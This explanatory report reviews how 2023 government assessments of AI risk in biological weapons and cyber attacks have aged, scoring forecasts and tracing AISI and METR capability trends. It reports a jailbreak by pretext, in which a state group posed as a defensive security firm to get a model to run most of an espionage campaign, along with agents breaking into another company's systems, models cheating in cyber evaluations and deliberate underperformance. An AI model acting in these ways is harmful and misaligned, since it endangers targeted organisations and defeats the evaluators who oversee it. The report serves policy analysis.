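The US government also assessed this risk. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the Department of Homeland Security for a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The department delivered it to the White House in April 2024, and the findings came out in June, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024).

The department warned that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland". It attributed these risks to attackers' "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct" attacks, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). Mary Ellen Callahan of the department said more directly in an interview with GZERO that AI was going to lower barriers "for all actors, including malign actors".

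This judgment is compatible with the UK's "still limited", although it sounds more alarming. The UK government described the impact of the systems it could see, while the department described what wider access might lead to. They also agreed about some of the obstacles. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reported that access to a laboratory was still a hurdle, although cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, could help someone develop parts of a weapon unnoticed. The department also pointed to gaps in US rules on biological and chemical security. The UK government had also written that AI posed risks where supply chains were already vulnerable.

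The department's judgment will probably last longer, mainly because no trial could disprove the claim that AI "may" create new risks. Its verbs "conceptualize" and "conduct" are more useful. Later studies support an improved ability to "conceptualize", at least for beginners doing written biology tasks, but the only large laboratory trial gives little support for an improved ability to "conduct". A revised report could separate the two abilities and give a different level of confidence for each.

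### What has expired and what people still dispute

The statement that studies "do not yet control" for web search was the first part of the 2023 judgment to go out of date. It was no longer true by the end of January 2024, about three months after the judgment. Anyone who reads it on the government's website today would still conclude that the basic research had not been done.

The uncertainty that followed from this gap lasted longer. By December 2025 at the latest, the UK AI Security Institute's protocol study had settled whether AI adds anything to web search for written and digital tasks. For laboratory work, this is still unclear, because the best available estimate ranges from a modest reduction in success to more than a doubling. A reviewer updating the government's sentence would first have to split it into separate claims about these two kinds of work.

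Whether AI's help with biological weapons is "still limited" remains in dispute. Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. In October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers weak protection.

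The 2025 trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. This supports Jia and colleagues on how quickly people can pick up basic skills, but it also means that people could do so without AI, which leaves less for AI to add. About 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence, even though the researchers had supplied the laboratory and materials.

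Before seeing the results, experts and experienced forecasters expected AI to help more than it did. They predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. METR reports that several people later lowered their risk estimates somewhat. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's answers.

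The same forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people would double, so they evidently did not expect risk to rise in proportion to uplift. An attacker also needs a motive, materials, and enough time without being caught, and a laboratory trial measures none of these. Two people could therefore accept all the trial's results and still disagree about whether the impact of AI is limited.

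No one has published a comparable laboratory trial with trained biologists, who may get more out of AI because they can recognise bad advice. Such a trial would be harder to run than one with beginners, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define. If AI helps experts most, researchers who test only beginners will be late to detect that help.

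## The UK's dated forecasts to 2025 and the 2023 statements that still hold

The UK government's 2023 judgments on agents and biological weapons had no end date. The government's forecasts in Annex B, on the security risks of generative AI, are easier to check because most were limited to 2025, which has passed, and many were given a probability.

### How the forecasts in Annex B work

The government chose a short forecast period because AI was changing quickly and nobody agreed on how to measure it. It expressed probabilities in phrases that each stand for a range. "Highly unlikely" means 10–20%, "unlikely" 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" 95–100%.

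An "unlikely" event has up to about a one-in-three chance of happening, which can be less reassuring than the word itself. Few ministers would ignore a one-in-three chance of fully automated hacking.

The forecasts' dates are vaguer than their probabilities. "By 2025" could mean by the start or the end of the year. The government also wrote of "the next 18 months", which ended in April 2025 if counted from October 2023. Counting from the misleading April 2025 date at the top of the web page gives October 2026 instead. The end of 2025 is probably the fairest deadline, because it gives each event the most time to happen.

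### Whether AI fully automated hacking

The government judged that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". The most systematic evidence on this comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which grades cyber security tasks by the professional experience a person would need: one to three years for apprentice level, three to ten for practitioner level, and at least ten for expert level. In late 2023, the best models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time. Two years later, the best models succeeded 50% of the time. In 2025, the institute also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks.

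A model that fails half its apprentice-level tasks is far from replacing a hacker, but a determined attacker may get better results from it than standard tests show. When the institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) that an ordinary scaffold needed.

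The closest real case came weeks before the deadline. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that misused the company's model, Claude. The law firm Paul, Weiss summarised the main figures in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. A Chinese state-sponsored group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a cyber security firm doing defensive tests, then tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

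People still did the other 10 to 20%, so the group had not fully automated its attack. The percentage doesn't show how much the human part mattered, because someone can do little of the work and still be essential to the attack, for example by picking the targets and approving each major step. The figures come from Anthropic, which can see activity by its model that outsiders can't.

The strict reading is better, because the word "fully" adds nothing on a looser one. If "computer hacking" includes breaking into one weakly defended machine, the event did happen, since models were doing comparable exercises without help in the institute's tests by 2025. The government could have avoided this ambiguity by describing the event in more detail, for example as an AI system breaking into a defended company network and stealing data with no human involvement after someone picks the target.

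### Scoring a forecast

A common way to mark a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

B = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

The midpoint of "unlikely" is 30%. On the strict reading, hacking was not fully automated, and the government scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. A forecast of 25% would have scored about 0.06 and a forecast of 35% about 0.12. On the loose reading, the government scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, so the wording of the event affects the score much more than the width of the range does.

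A single score is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Anyone who gave a 30% chance to an event that didn't happen would get the government's score of 0.09. If the true chance was 30%, a forecaster who knew this would score 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 the other three, averaging 0.21, which is worse than the government's score.

### Open models, malware and supply chains

The government judged that open-source models were "highly unlikely to be more capable" than the leading commercial ones by 2025. The UK AI Security Institute measured how long it took an open model to match each leading closed one. The gap was about four months on a general index of mathematics, coding and reasoning, and at most eight months on METR's time horizon tasks. Open models were therefore still behind, and the forecast scores about 0.02.

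The forecast was right, but readers could easily have found it too reassuring. The gap narrowed for a year and a half until January 2025, and after that the trend depended on the test. On these measures, anyone could download a model as capable as the best commercial one within eight months. For someone worried about misuse, that delay matters more than which kind of model is ahead.

The forecast about malware is much harder to score. The government wrote that criminals would be "less likely", a phrase that isn't on its scale, to succeed in using generative AI to create novel malware. It probably meant that they were less likely to succeed at this than at using AI for fraud, impersonation and the other crimes listed just before. Later evidence fits that reading. In May 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that attackers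 were almost certainly already using AI for "basic malware generation", which need not produce novel malware.

The word "novel" in the forecast is also ambiguous. The UK government's main discussion paper, published alongside Annex B, reported that AI had already helped to create viruses that change over time to avoid detection. If those viruses count as novel and the people who made them count as criminals, the forecast was already wrong when it was published.

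The government made its most confident forecast about sophisticated physical attacks, writing that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly remain an impediment" to using generative AI for them. This is probably true, but it would be hard to disprove, because an attacker who has to buy even one controlled ingredient still faces an impediment. The large laboratory trial of 2025 didn't test the forecast, since the researchers supplied the materials, and the absence of a known attack doesn't prove it, because attackers may have lacked skill or motive. The government could have made a better forecast by naming an obstacle, such as the screening of DNA orders, and estimating how many buyers it would stop.

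| Forecast in Annex B | Probability (midpoint) | Outcome by the end of 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates hacking | 30% | No, on the strict reading | 0.09 |
| The pace of AI development slows | 30% | No sign of it in the institute's tests | 0.09 |
| Open models overtake the best commercial ones | 15% | No | 0.02 |
| Supply chains still impede sophisticated physical attacks | 97.5% | Probably yes, but hard to test | Under 0.01 if yes |
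| Criminals create novel malware with AI | None given ("less likely") | Depends on "novel" | Can't be scored |
| Synthetic media make up a large share of online content by 2026 | None given ("could") | No threshold given | Can't be scored |

The average score for the top three forecasts is about 0.07, far better than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Under the loose reading of the hacking forecast, the average would rise to 0.20. Three forecasts are too few to judge the government's skill, especially as all three were forecasts that something would not happen.

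One of the government's broadest claims, that generative AI would amplify existing risks more than create wholly new ones, still holds after the period it covered. In November 2026, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, predicted a possibly unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. He blamed old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale, rather than AI having "invented new ways to attack us", according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026).

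The NCSC's incident figures fit this. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. However, the figures don't measure how much AI helped the attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's systems, which is harder to call an existing risk, but this happened after the period the forecast covered.

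### The National Cyber Security Centre's dated assessments

The NCSC has published three assessments of how AI affects the cyber threat, each with an end date. The first, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out in January 2024 and ran to 2025. The second came out in May 2025 and ran to 2027. The third, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, came out in November 2026 and runs to 2028. The gaps between them were about 15 and 18 months, and the agency replaced each of the first two before its end date had clearly passed.

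The 2024 assessment is the easiest to check because the agency judged each type of attacker and stage of attack separately. The agency expected AI to give novices a "significant uplift" in phishing and similar deception, from a low base, but no uplift in moving from one compromised machine to others. It expected organised crime groups to get only a minimal uplift in making malware. A reviewer could compare each forecast with later evidence and replace only those that proved wrong. However, the agency did not define the levels of uplift numerically, and its scale confusingly ranks plain "uplift" above "moderate uplift".

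The agency's 2024 assessment also assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, meaning AI with a transformative effect on society. Such a breakthrough would undermine the assessment, and the agency said that the assumption "should be kept under review". This is close to an update trigger, an event that prompts a revision outside the schedule, but the agency didn't specify what would count as a breakthrough. In 2025 it dropped the assumption and wrote instead that "technical surprise is likely", which is a fair warning but doesn't help anyone decide when to stop relying on the document.

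The agency's view changed most on finding flaws in software. In 2024, it expected this work to keep relying on human expertise in the near term, and any limited benefit from AI to go to attackers who were already capable. Sixteen months later, it judged it "highly likely" that AI help with finding and exploiting flaws would be the most significant development.

Even the agency's 2025 view may have been too cautious about who would be able to find unknown flaws. It tied this ability to skilled attackers who could adapt AI models or build their own. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* has since described a general commercial model, Claude Mythos Preview, that according to Anthropic can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks by itself. The model had already found thousands of serious ones.

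In 2023, the UK government called it "unlikely" that AI would fully automate hacking. In 2025, the NCSC used the same word for "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" in the period to 2027, and added that skilled people would need to stay involved. "Advanced" and "end-to-end" describe something harder to achieve. A reader who noticed only the repeated "unlikely" would miss that the NCSC was no longer assessing simpler attacks.

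Two events in the past eighteen months have cast doubt on the 2025 forecast that a fully automated advanced attack was unlikely. Six months after the forecast came out, Anthropic reported the campaign in which Claude did most of the work. The OpenAI agents' break-in of July 2026 may already count as a fully automated advanced attack, depending on how much people directed it and what "advanced" means. If it does count, the forecast scores 0.49, reading "unlikely" as a 30% chance. That would not prove the agency wrong, because events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. But a policymaker who had taken "unlikely" to mean that no such attack would happen would have been badly prepared.

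Some of the agency's forecasts to 2028 are easier to score. It considers a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure involving AI-powered malware "highly likely" by 2028. If "highly likely" is taken as 85%, the midpoint of its range, the forecast will get a Brier score of about 0.02 if the attack happens and 0.72 if it doesn't. Someone will still have to decide what counts as AI-powered and whether "by 2028" includes 2028. The forecast that hostile states will "routinely" use AI for cyber operations is harder to score, because much of the evidence will be secret and nobody has defined "routinely".

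An assessment can also go out of date before its end date. On 1 December 2026, a few weeks after its third assessment, the NCSC published a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The post was a response to news that two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. An organisation that had planned its defences only from the November assessment would have missed this warning.

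### Statements from 2023 that still hold

Much of the UK government's 2023 discussion paper describes technical problems that were unsolved at the time and the conditions under which companies develop AI. These parts have remained more accurate than the parts about what AI can do, although some statements need to be split into separate claims before anyone can check them.

**Evaluation is still difficult.** The government wrote that tests of a model's behaviour can't cover every weakness, and that models might be more capable than tests indicated. Evidence from 2026 supports this. METR warned that its longest time-horizon estimates were unreliable, and the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test can no longer measure the full ability of the best models. The government also called safety testing "ad-hoc", with no scientific grounding, which no longer fairly describes the best work.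 The institute, for example, compares models with human experts and reports its margins of error.

**People can still get around safeguards.** The government noted in 2023 that simple tricks were often enough to make a model comply with a harmful request. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, such tricks still worked on some recent systems, and the institute's experts got past even the best defences. The tests cover models released up to October 2025, so they support the statement less strongly today than they did a year ago.

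**Incentives for safety still look weak.** The government argued that AI companies might invest too little in safety because other people bear much of the harm. The institute's results are consistent with this. It found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Resistance depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into defences, and some had evidently done much less than others. The NCSC also warned in 2025 that developers might prioritise fast release over security.

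The 2026 evidence on incentives is less direct. Horne complained that organisations had got away with "doing tech on the cheap" for decades, harming their customers and the country. His remark was about organisations and supply chains in general, so it supports the economic argument but doesn't show how AI companies behave. Checking the 2023 statement properly would require evidence on those companies' safety spending or on releases they delayed.

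**Developers still can't reliably prevent unintended behaviour.** In 2023, the government called this an unsolved research problem, and the agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 are a clear sign that it still is. The government also wrote that developers had little understanding of how their models work inside. Researchers have made some progress since then. The UK AI Security Institute trained small programs to detect from a model's internal activity when it was deliberately underperforming. The programs worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger one doing a more complex task.

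### Which kinds of statement go out of date fastest

The 2023 papers suggest a rough classification.

| Kind of statement | Example from 2023 | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can't do yet | AI is "less mature" at finding software flaws | Quickly, and almost always because AI improves |
| What AI can already do | Models have "some ability" to troubleshoot experiments | Rarely becomes false, but soon understates what AI can do |
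| How two things compare | Open models trail the best commercial ones | In either direction, depending on which side moves faster |
| Unsolved technical problems | People can bypass safeguards | Slowly, and often only in part |
| Institutions and incentives | Governments have little capacity to test models | When someone decides to change it |

A statement that AI can't do a task to a given standard can go from true to false, but not back again. New models can raise the best result achieved on the task but can't lower it, because the earlier result still stands. One success by one model is enough to disprove the statement, and developers keep releasing models.

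Statements about the limits of current AI can also go out of date quickly. Within about nine months of one such statement, models were better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. The claim that agents fail most two-hour software tasks held for about 21 months. The government also wrote in 2023 that AI gave hackers only limited help, because models "often hallucinate or otherwise give unhelpful answers". That poorly describes the model that carried out most of the 2025 espionage campaign.

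Some of the 2023 statements still hold. The judgment that AI couldn't copy itself across the internet unaided was still correct in December 2025, and beginners with AI did no better than those without it at completing the core laboratory sequence. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar limit in the design of plasmids, small circles of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. Models could find the right DNA sequences online with only general instructions, but they struggled to complete the whole design and made errors such as joining the sequences in the wrong order.

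All of these tasks require a long series of steps to go right, and some require a person to do skilled work by hand. This suggests that claims that AI can't do a whole task will stay true longer than claims that it can't do a particular step. But once models can do every step, claims about the whole task may soon become false too, as happened with simulated network attacks in 2026.

The rule that capability judgments fail in only one direction also has exceptions. Corrected measurements can lower an estimate, as with the memorised coding problems, and better safeguards can reduce what the public can get a model to do. Assessors should therefore specify whether "AI systems" refers to the underlying model or the version people can use.

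Statements about institutions can also go out of date quickly. The government wrote in October 2023 that there was "little government capacity" to test models independently. The UK's own institute began testing the following month and had studied more than 30 systems within two years. The statement went out of date in the UK without any scientific discovery, because ministers had already decided to build that capacity. Such a change is much easier to date than a change in what AI can do, and a government can revise the relevant sentence on the day it acts.

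Some statements last mainly because they are cautious. The government's statement that there "may be" insufficient incentives for safety is as hard to disprove as the US Homeland Security warning about what AI "may" do. The claim that people can bypass safeguards is more useful, because a system that resisted every expert attack for a year would count against it. An assessor could write long-lasting judgments by relying on "may" and "could", but readers would learn very little from them. The hacking forecast expired after about two years and the event it predicted was ambiguous, but it gave readers a probability to use in planning and a date on which to check it.

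## Why measured rates of progress also go out of date

A government could publish a rate of progress along with its assessment of current capabilities, so that readers can update an old assessment themselves. If AI agents could complete 16-minute tasks when the assessment came out, and that length doubles every eight months, a reader a year later can work out that the figure should now be about 45 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published such a rate for cyber security tasks, but it was out of date within a few months.

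### How AISI's estimate changed

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every eight months, and it published that figure in December in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reported that its internal estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February. By May, AISI had also tested two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

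AISI had therefore replaced its figure about two months after publishing it, but readers of the December report could not know this until May.

With a doubling time of eight months, task length grows by a factor of 2.8 in one year and 8 in two. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of 5.9 in one year and about 34 in two. If the faster rate held for two years, an estimate based on the slower rate would be about four times too low.

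In December, the UK AI Security Institute had described eight months as "an estimated upper bound", so the true doubling time could well have been shorter, and the later estimate doesn't contradict the December one. However, the report's summary left out that qualification, and many policymakers read only the summary.

The two estimates also cover different periods. The chart in the December report starts in early 2023, while the 4.7-month estimate covers only the time since late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. A longer period includes more of the slower early years. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, got doubling times for cyber tasks of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. A correctly calculated rate can therefore still mislead readers if it is given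 without a start date.

Forecasts extrapolated from published rates have gone out of date too. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the leading time horizon at 50% success on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run rate implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she had raised her forecast in case progress had sped up. Five weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and by early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

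### From timed tasks to a doubling time

AISI starts with a set of self-contained hacking tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and uses experts' time estimates for the rest.

It then records how often each model succeeds and fits a curve like METR's to find the model's time horizon. METR usually reports horizons at 50% success, but AISI focuses on 80% in its May results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success.

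Finally, AISI takes the horizons of the most capable models at each point in time and fits an exponential curve to them:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t / D)

Here h₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time in months. Going from 16 minutes to two hours takes about 2.9 doublings, which is 23 months if D is 8 and 14 months if D is 4.7. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the leading models had reached roughly two hours by mid-2026, about nine months after Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate analyses, but it suggests that progress was faster than even the 4.7-month doubling time predicts.

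Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon but doesn't necessarily change the doubling time. On METR's curve, the horizon at 80% success is the horizon at 50% multiplied by 4^(−1/b), where b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b is the same for every model, both horizons double equally fast, and in November AISI did estimate a doubling time of eight months at both success rates. If newer models have a higher b, because they rarely fail at tasks well within their reach, the horizon at 80% will grow faster than the horizon at 50%.

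AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. This keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. In simulated network attacks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably keep improving with more.

### How reliable the doubling time is

Only six of AISI's tasks take humans eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. If those six are unusually easy for AI, the estimated time horizons of the best models are too high, and a larger set of long tasks would lower the estimates.

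Mistakes in the human times distort the doubling time if the percentage error varies with task length. If every task really takes twice as long as AISI estimates, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. But suppose the short tasks have accurate times, while a task listed at 12 hours really takes an expert six. The newest models would then appear to have improved more than they had, and the measured doubling time would be too short. This is a concern because AISI's times are least certain for the longest tasks.

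AISI also had few models to fit the curve to. When it left out each model in turn, the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on any one model. But this check can't reveal a fault in the tasks, because all the models were tested on the same ones.

Other researchers have used different tasks. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, describes a June 2025 estimate that used five cyber security tests and found a doubling time of about five months. That was faster than the rate AISI estimated in November. But Peters put the best models' horizon at six minutes at a 50% success rate, while AISI's tests showed them completing tasks of over an hour at the same success rate by mid-2025. The two sets of results were much closer on the rate of progress than on what models could do at the time.

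METR's estimated rate of progress in software has also risen. METR originally found a doubling time of seven months, and its revised set of tasks gave a faster rate, according to *METR Time Horizons*. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results since late 2024, or 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included.

| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, original | Software | From 2019 | 7 months |
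| Peters, June 2025 | Cyber security | To mid-2025 | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber security | From early 2023 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber security | From late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Cyber security | From 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI's calculation from METR's results, May 2026 | Software | From late 2024 | 4.2 months |

The recent estimates agree closely enough to support a doubling time of roughly four to six months since 2024, but they don't show that this pace will continue. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing. Developers can quickly multiply their spending on a training method only while it is a small part of their budget. So far, AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5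 suggest no such slowdown.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer shows differences between them. The longest of AISI's six long cyber tasks takes an expert 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

To calculate a time horizon, researchers need tasks that a model sometimes fails. If it almost never fails, they can tell that its horizon is long but not how long, so the upper end of the error range becomes very large. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But the limit also makes the test less like the conditions in which a well-funded attacker would use the model.

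Saturation can hide further progress and make models look more capable than they are. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, went from nearly impossible for AI models to solved within eight months. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all its environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

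That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%. Depending on the setup, assessors could accurately report that AI had solved ARC-AGI-3 or that the model still failed a substantial part of it. Either way, March's judgment that the best models fail almost completely was out of date within eight months.

Evaluators can respond with longer and more realistic tests. AISI has two simulated attacks on small company networks, in which the model starts with access to part of the network and has to work its way through the rest. One, *The Last Ones*, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

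No model had completed the other simulation, *Cooling Tower*, until the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so these results don't show that the models could break into a well-protected company. AISI plans to add defences and build new simulations. It doesn't calculate time horizons from the simulations because it has only two, so the published rate currently leaves out the tests that best resemble a real attack.

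### How an estimate can change without a new model

Giving models more computing power can increase their measured time horizon. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the time horizon of the same leading models on the same tasks rose from roughly two hours to 14. Around 8% of the tasks were solved only when models had at least 10 million tokens.

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first because they need the most tokens. AISI found that agents use thousands of tokens on work that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. No model AISI tested could complete *The Last Ones* with fewer than 30 million tokens.

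Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the token limit also affects the measured rate of progress. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A doubling time of 4.7 months at the lower limit would then be about 2.9 months at the higher one. AISI published this in mid-2026, and its blog listed no newer estimate of the doubling time as of late October.

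The effect varies between subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Larger computing budgets helped substantially in cyber security, mathematics and some software work, but on a medical benchmark every model stopped improving within the usual budget. Extra computing seems to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. In the cyber tests, the researchers also told models whether they had succeeded, which makes it easier to keep trying until something works.

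The right budget for a risk assessment depends on whose use of AI it is assessing. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets indicate what well-resourced groups could do, while results at low budgets are more relevant to people with little money. As the price per token falls, more people will be able to afford high budgets. A price cut could therefore make a judgment about what ordinary criminals can do with AI out of date.

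**Better scaffolds** can matter as much as a new generation of models. On the SWE-bench coding test, the UK AI Security Institute found that new models with a basic scaffold had not caught up with the best agents built on the previous generation. The best scaffolds' advantage had begun to shrink in its latest tests, but this may only be because the benchmark was close to saturation.

Test results can differ between checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save as they train it. AISI tested one checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one, which was the first to complete both network simulations. An assessor who recorded only the model's name would not know which result applied.

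**Corrections to the tests** can lower an estimate. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If evaluators count cheating attempts as successes, the measured time horizon will be too long, and if newer models cheat more often, the measured doubling time will be too short.

### Whether progress is accelerating

A published rate of progress is most useful if the rate stays constant. Epoch AI tested whether it had stayed constant by fitting several kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and checking how well each curve predicted results that weren't used to fit it. It found strong evidence on three of the four measures that progress had sped up since 2023. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the line for reasoning models rising two to three times as fast.

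This suggests that a change in how developers build models caused much of the acceleration. If so, the rate could settle at its new, higher level. If AI is instead speeding up the research that produces better AI, the rate could keep rising.

METR looked for this effect inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its staff reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews, and they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

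The result depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested this lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But outsiders can't properly check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the terms of the work let Anthropic remove non-public information, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

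Google DeepMind had reported in October, in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), that the rate of progress was steady. According to Decrypt's account of the findings, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of AI capability showed no significant acceleration. The new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

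| | METR on Anthropic | Google DeepMind on itself |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the judgment | Outside evaluator with internal access | The developer |
| Main measure | Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | Google's own capability index |
| Finding | About twice the earlier rate | Steady rate |
| Explanation | Mostly AI's help with research | More computing and investment, for the latest model's above-trend score |
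| Main weakness | Most of the key evidence is secret | The company assessed its own progress |

Both findings could be right, because one company may have sped up while another had not. They could also differ because of the indexes. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. A time horizon that doubles every five months is a straight line on a logarithmic scale but an ever-steeper curve in hours, so one person could describe the results as steady and another could describe them as accelerating.

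Google's finding also became harder to interpret within two months. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, because if improvements become harder to find, a company may need more help from AI to keep progressing at the same rate.

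*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the same idea to estimate how much help Anthropic would need to double its rate of progress. Algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, because progress also comes from more training compute. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easier ideas run out sooner.

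Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to the estimate, but people often misjudge their own productivity. The estimate also relies on a very simple model of research. Naam found that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete in the company's own work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's tests predicted. Faster progress on tests may therefore add less to research than the scores suggest.

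Governments may be late to notice a real acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. That explanation no longer fitted once METR included Anthropic's unreleased models. Assessors who see only released models have older evidence than the developers do.

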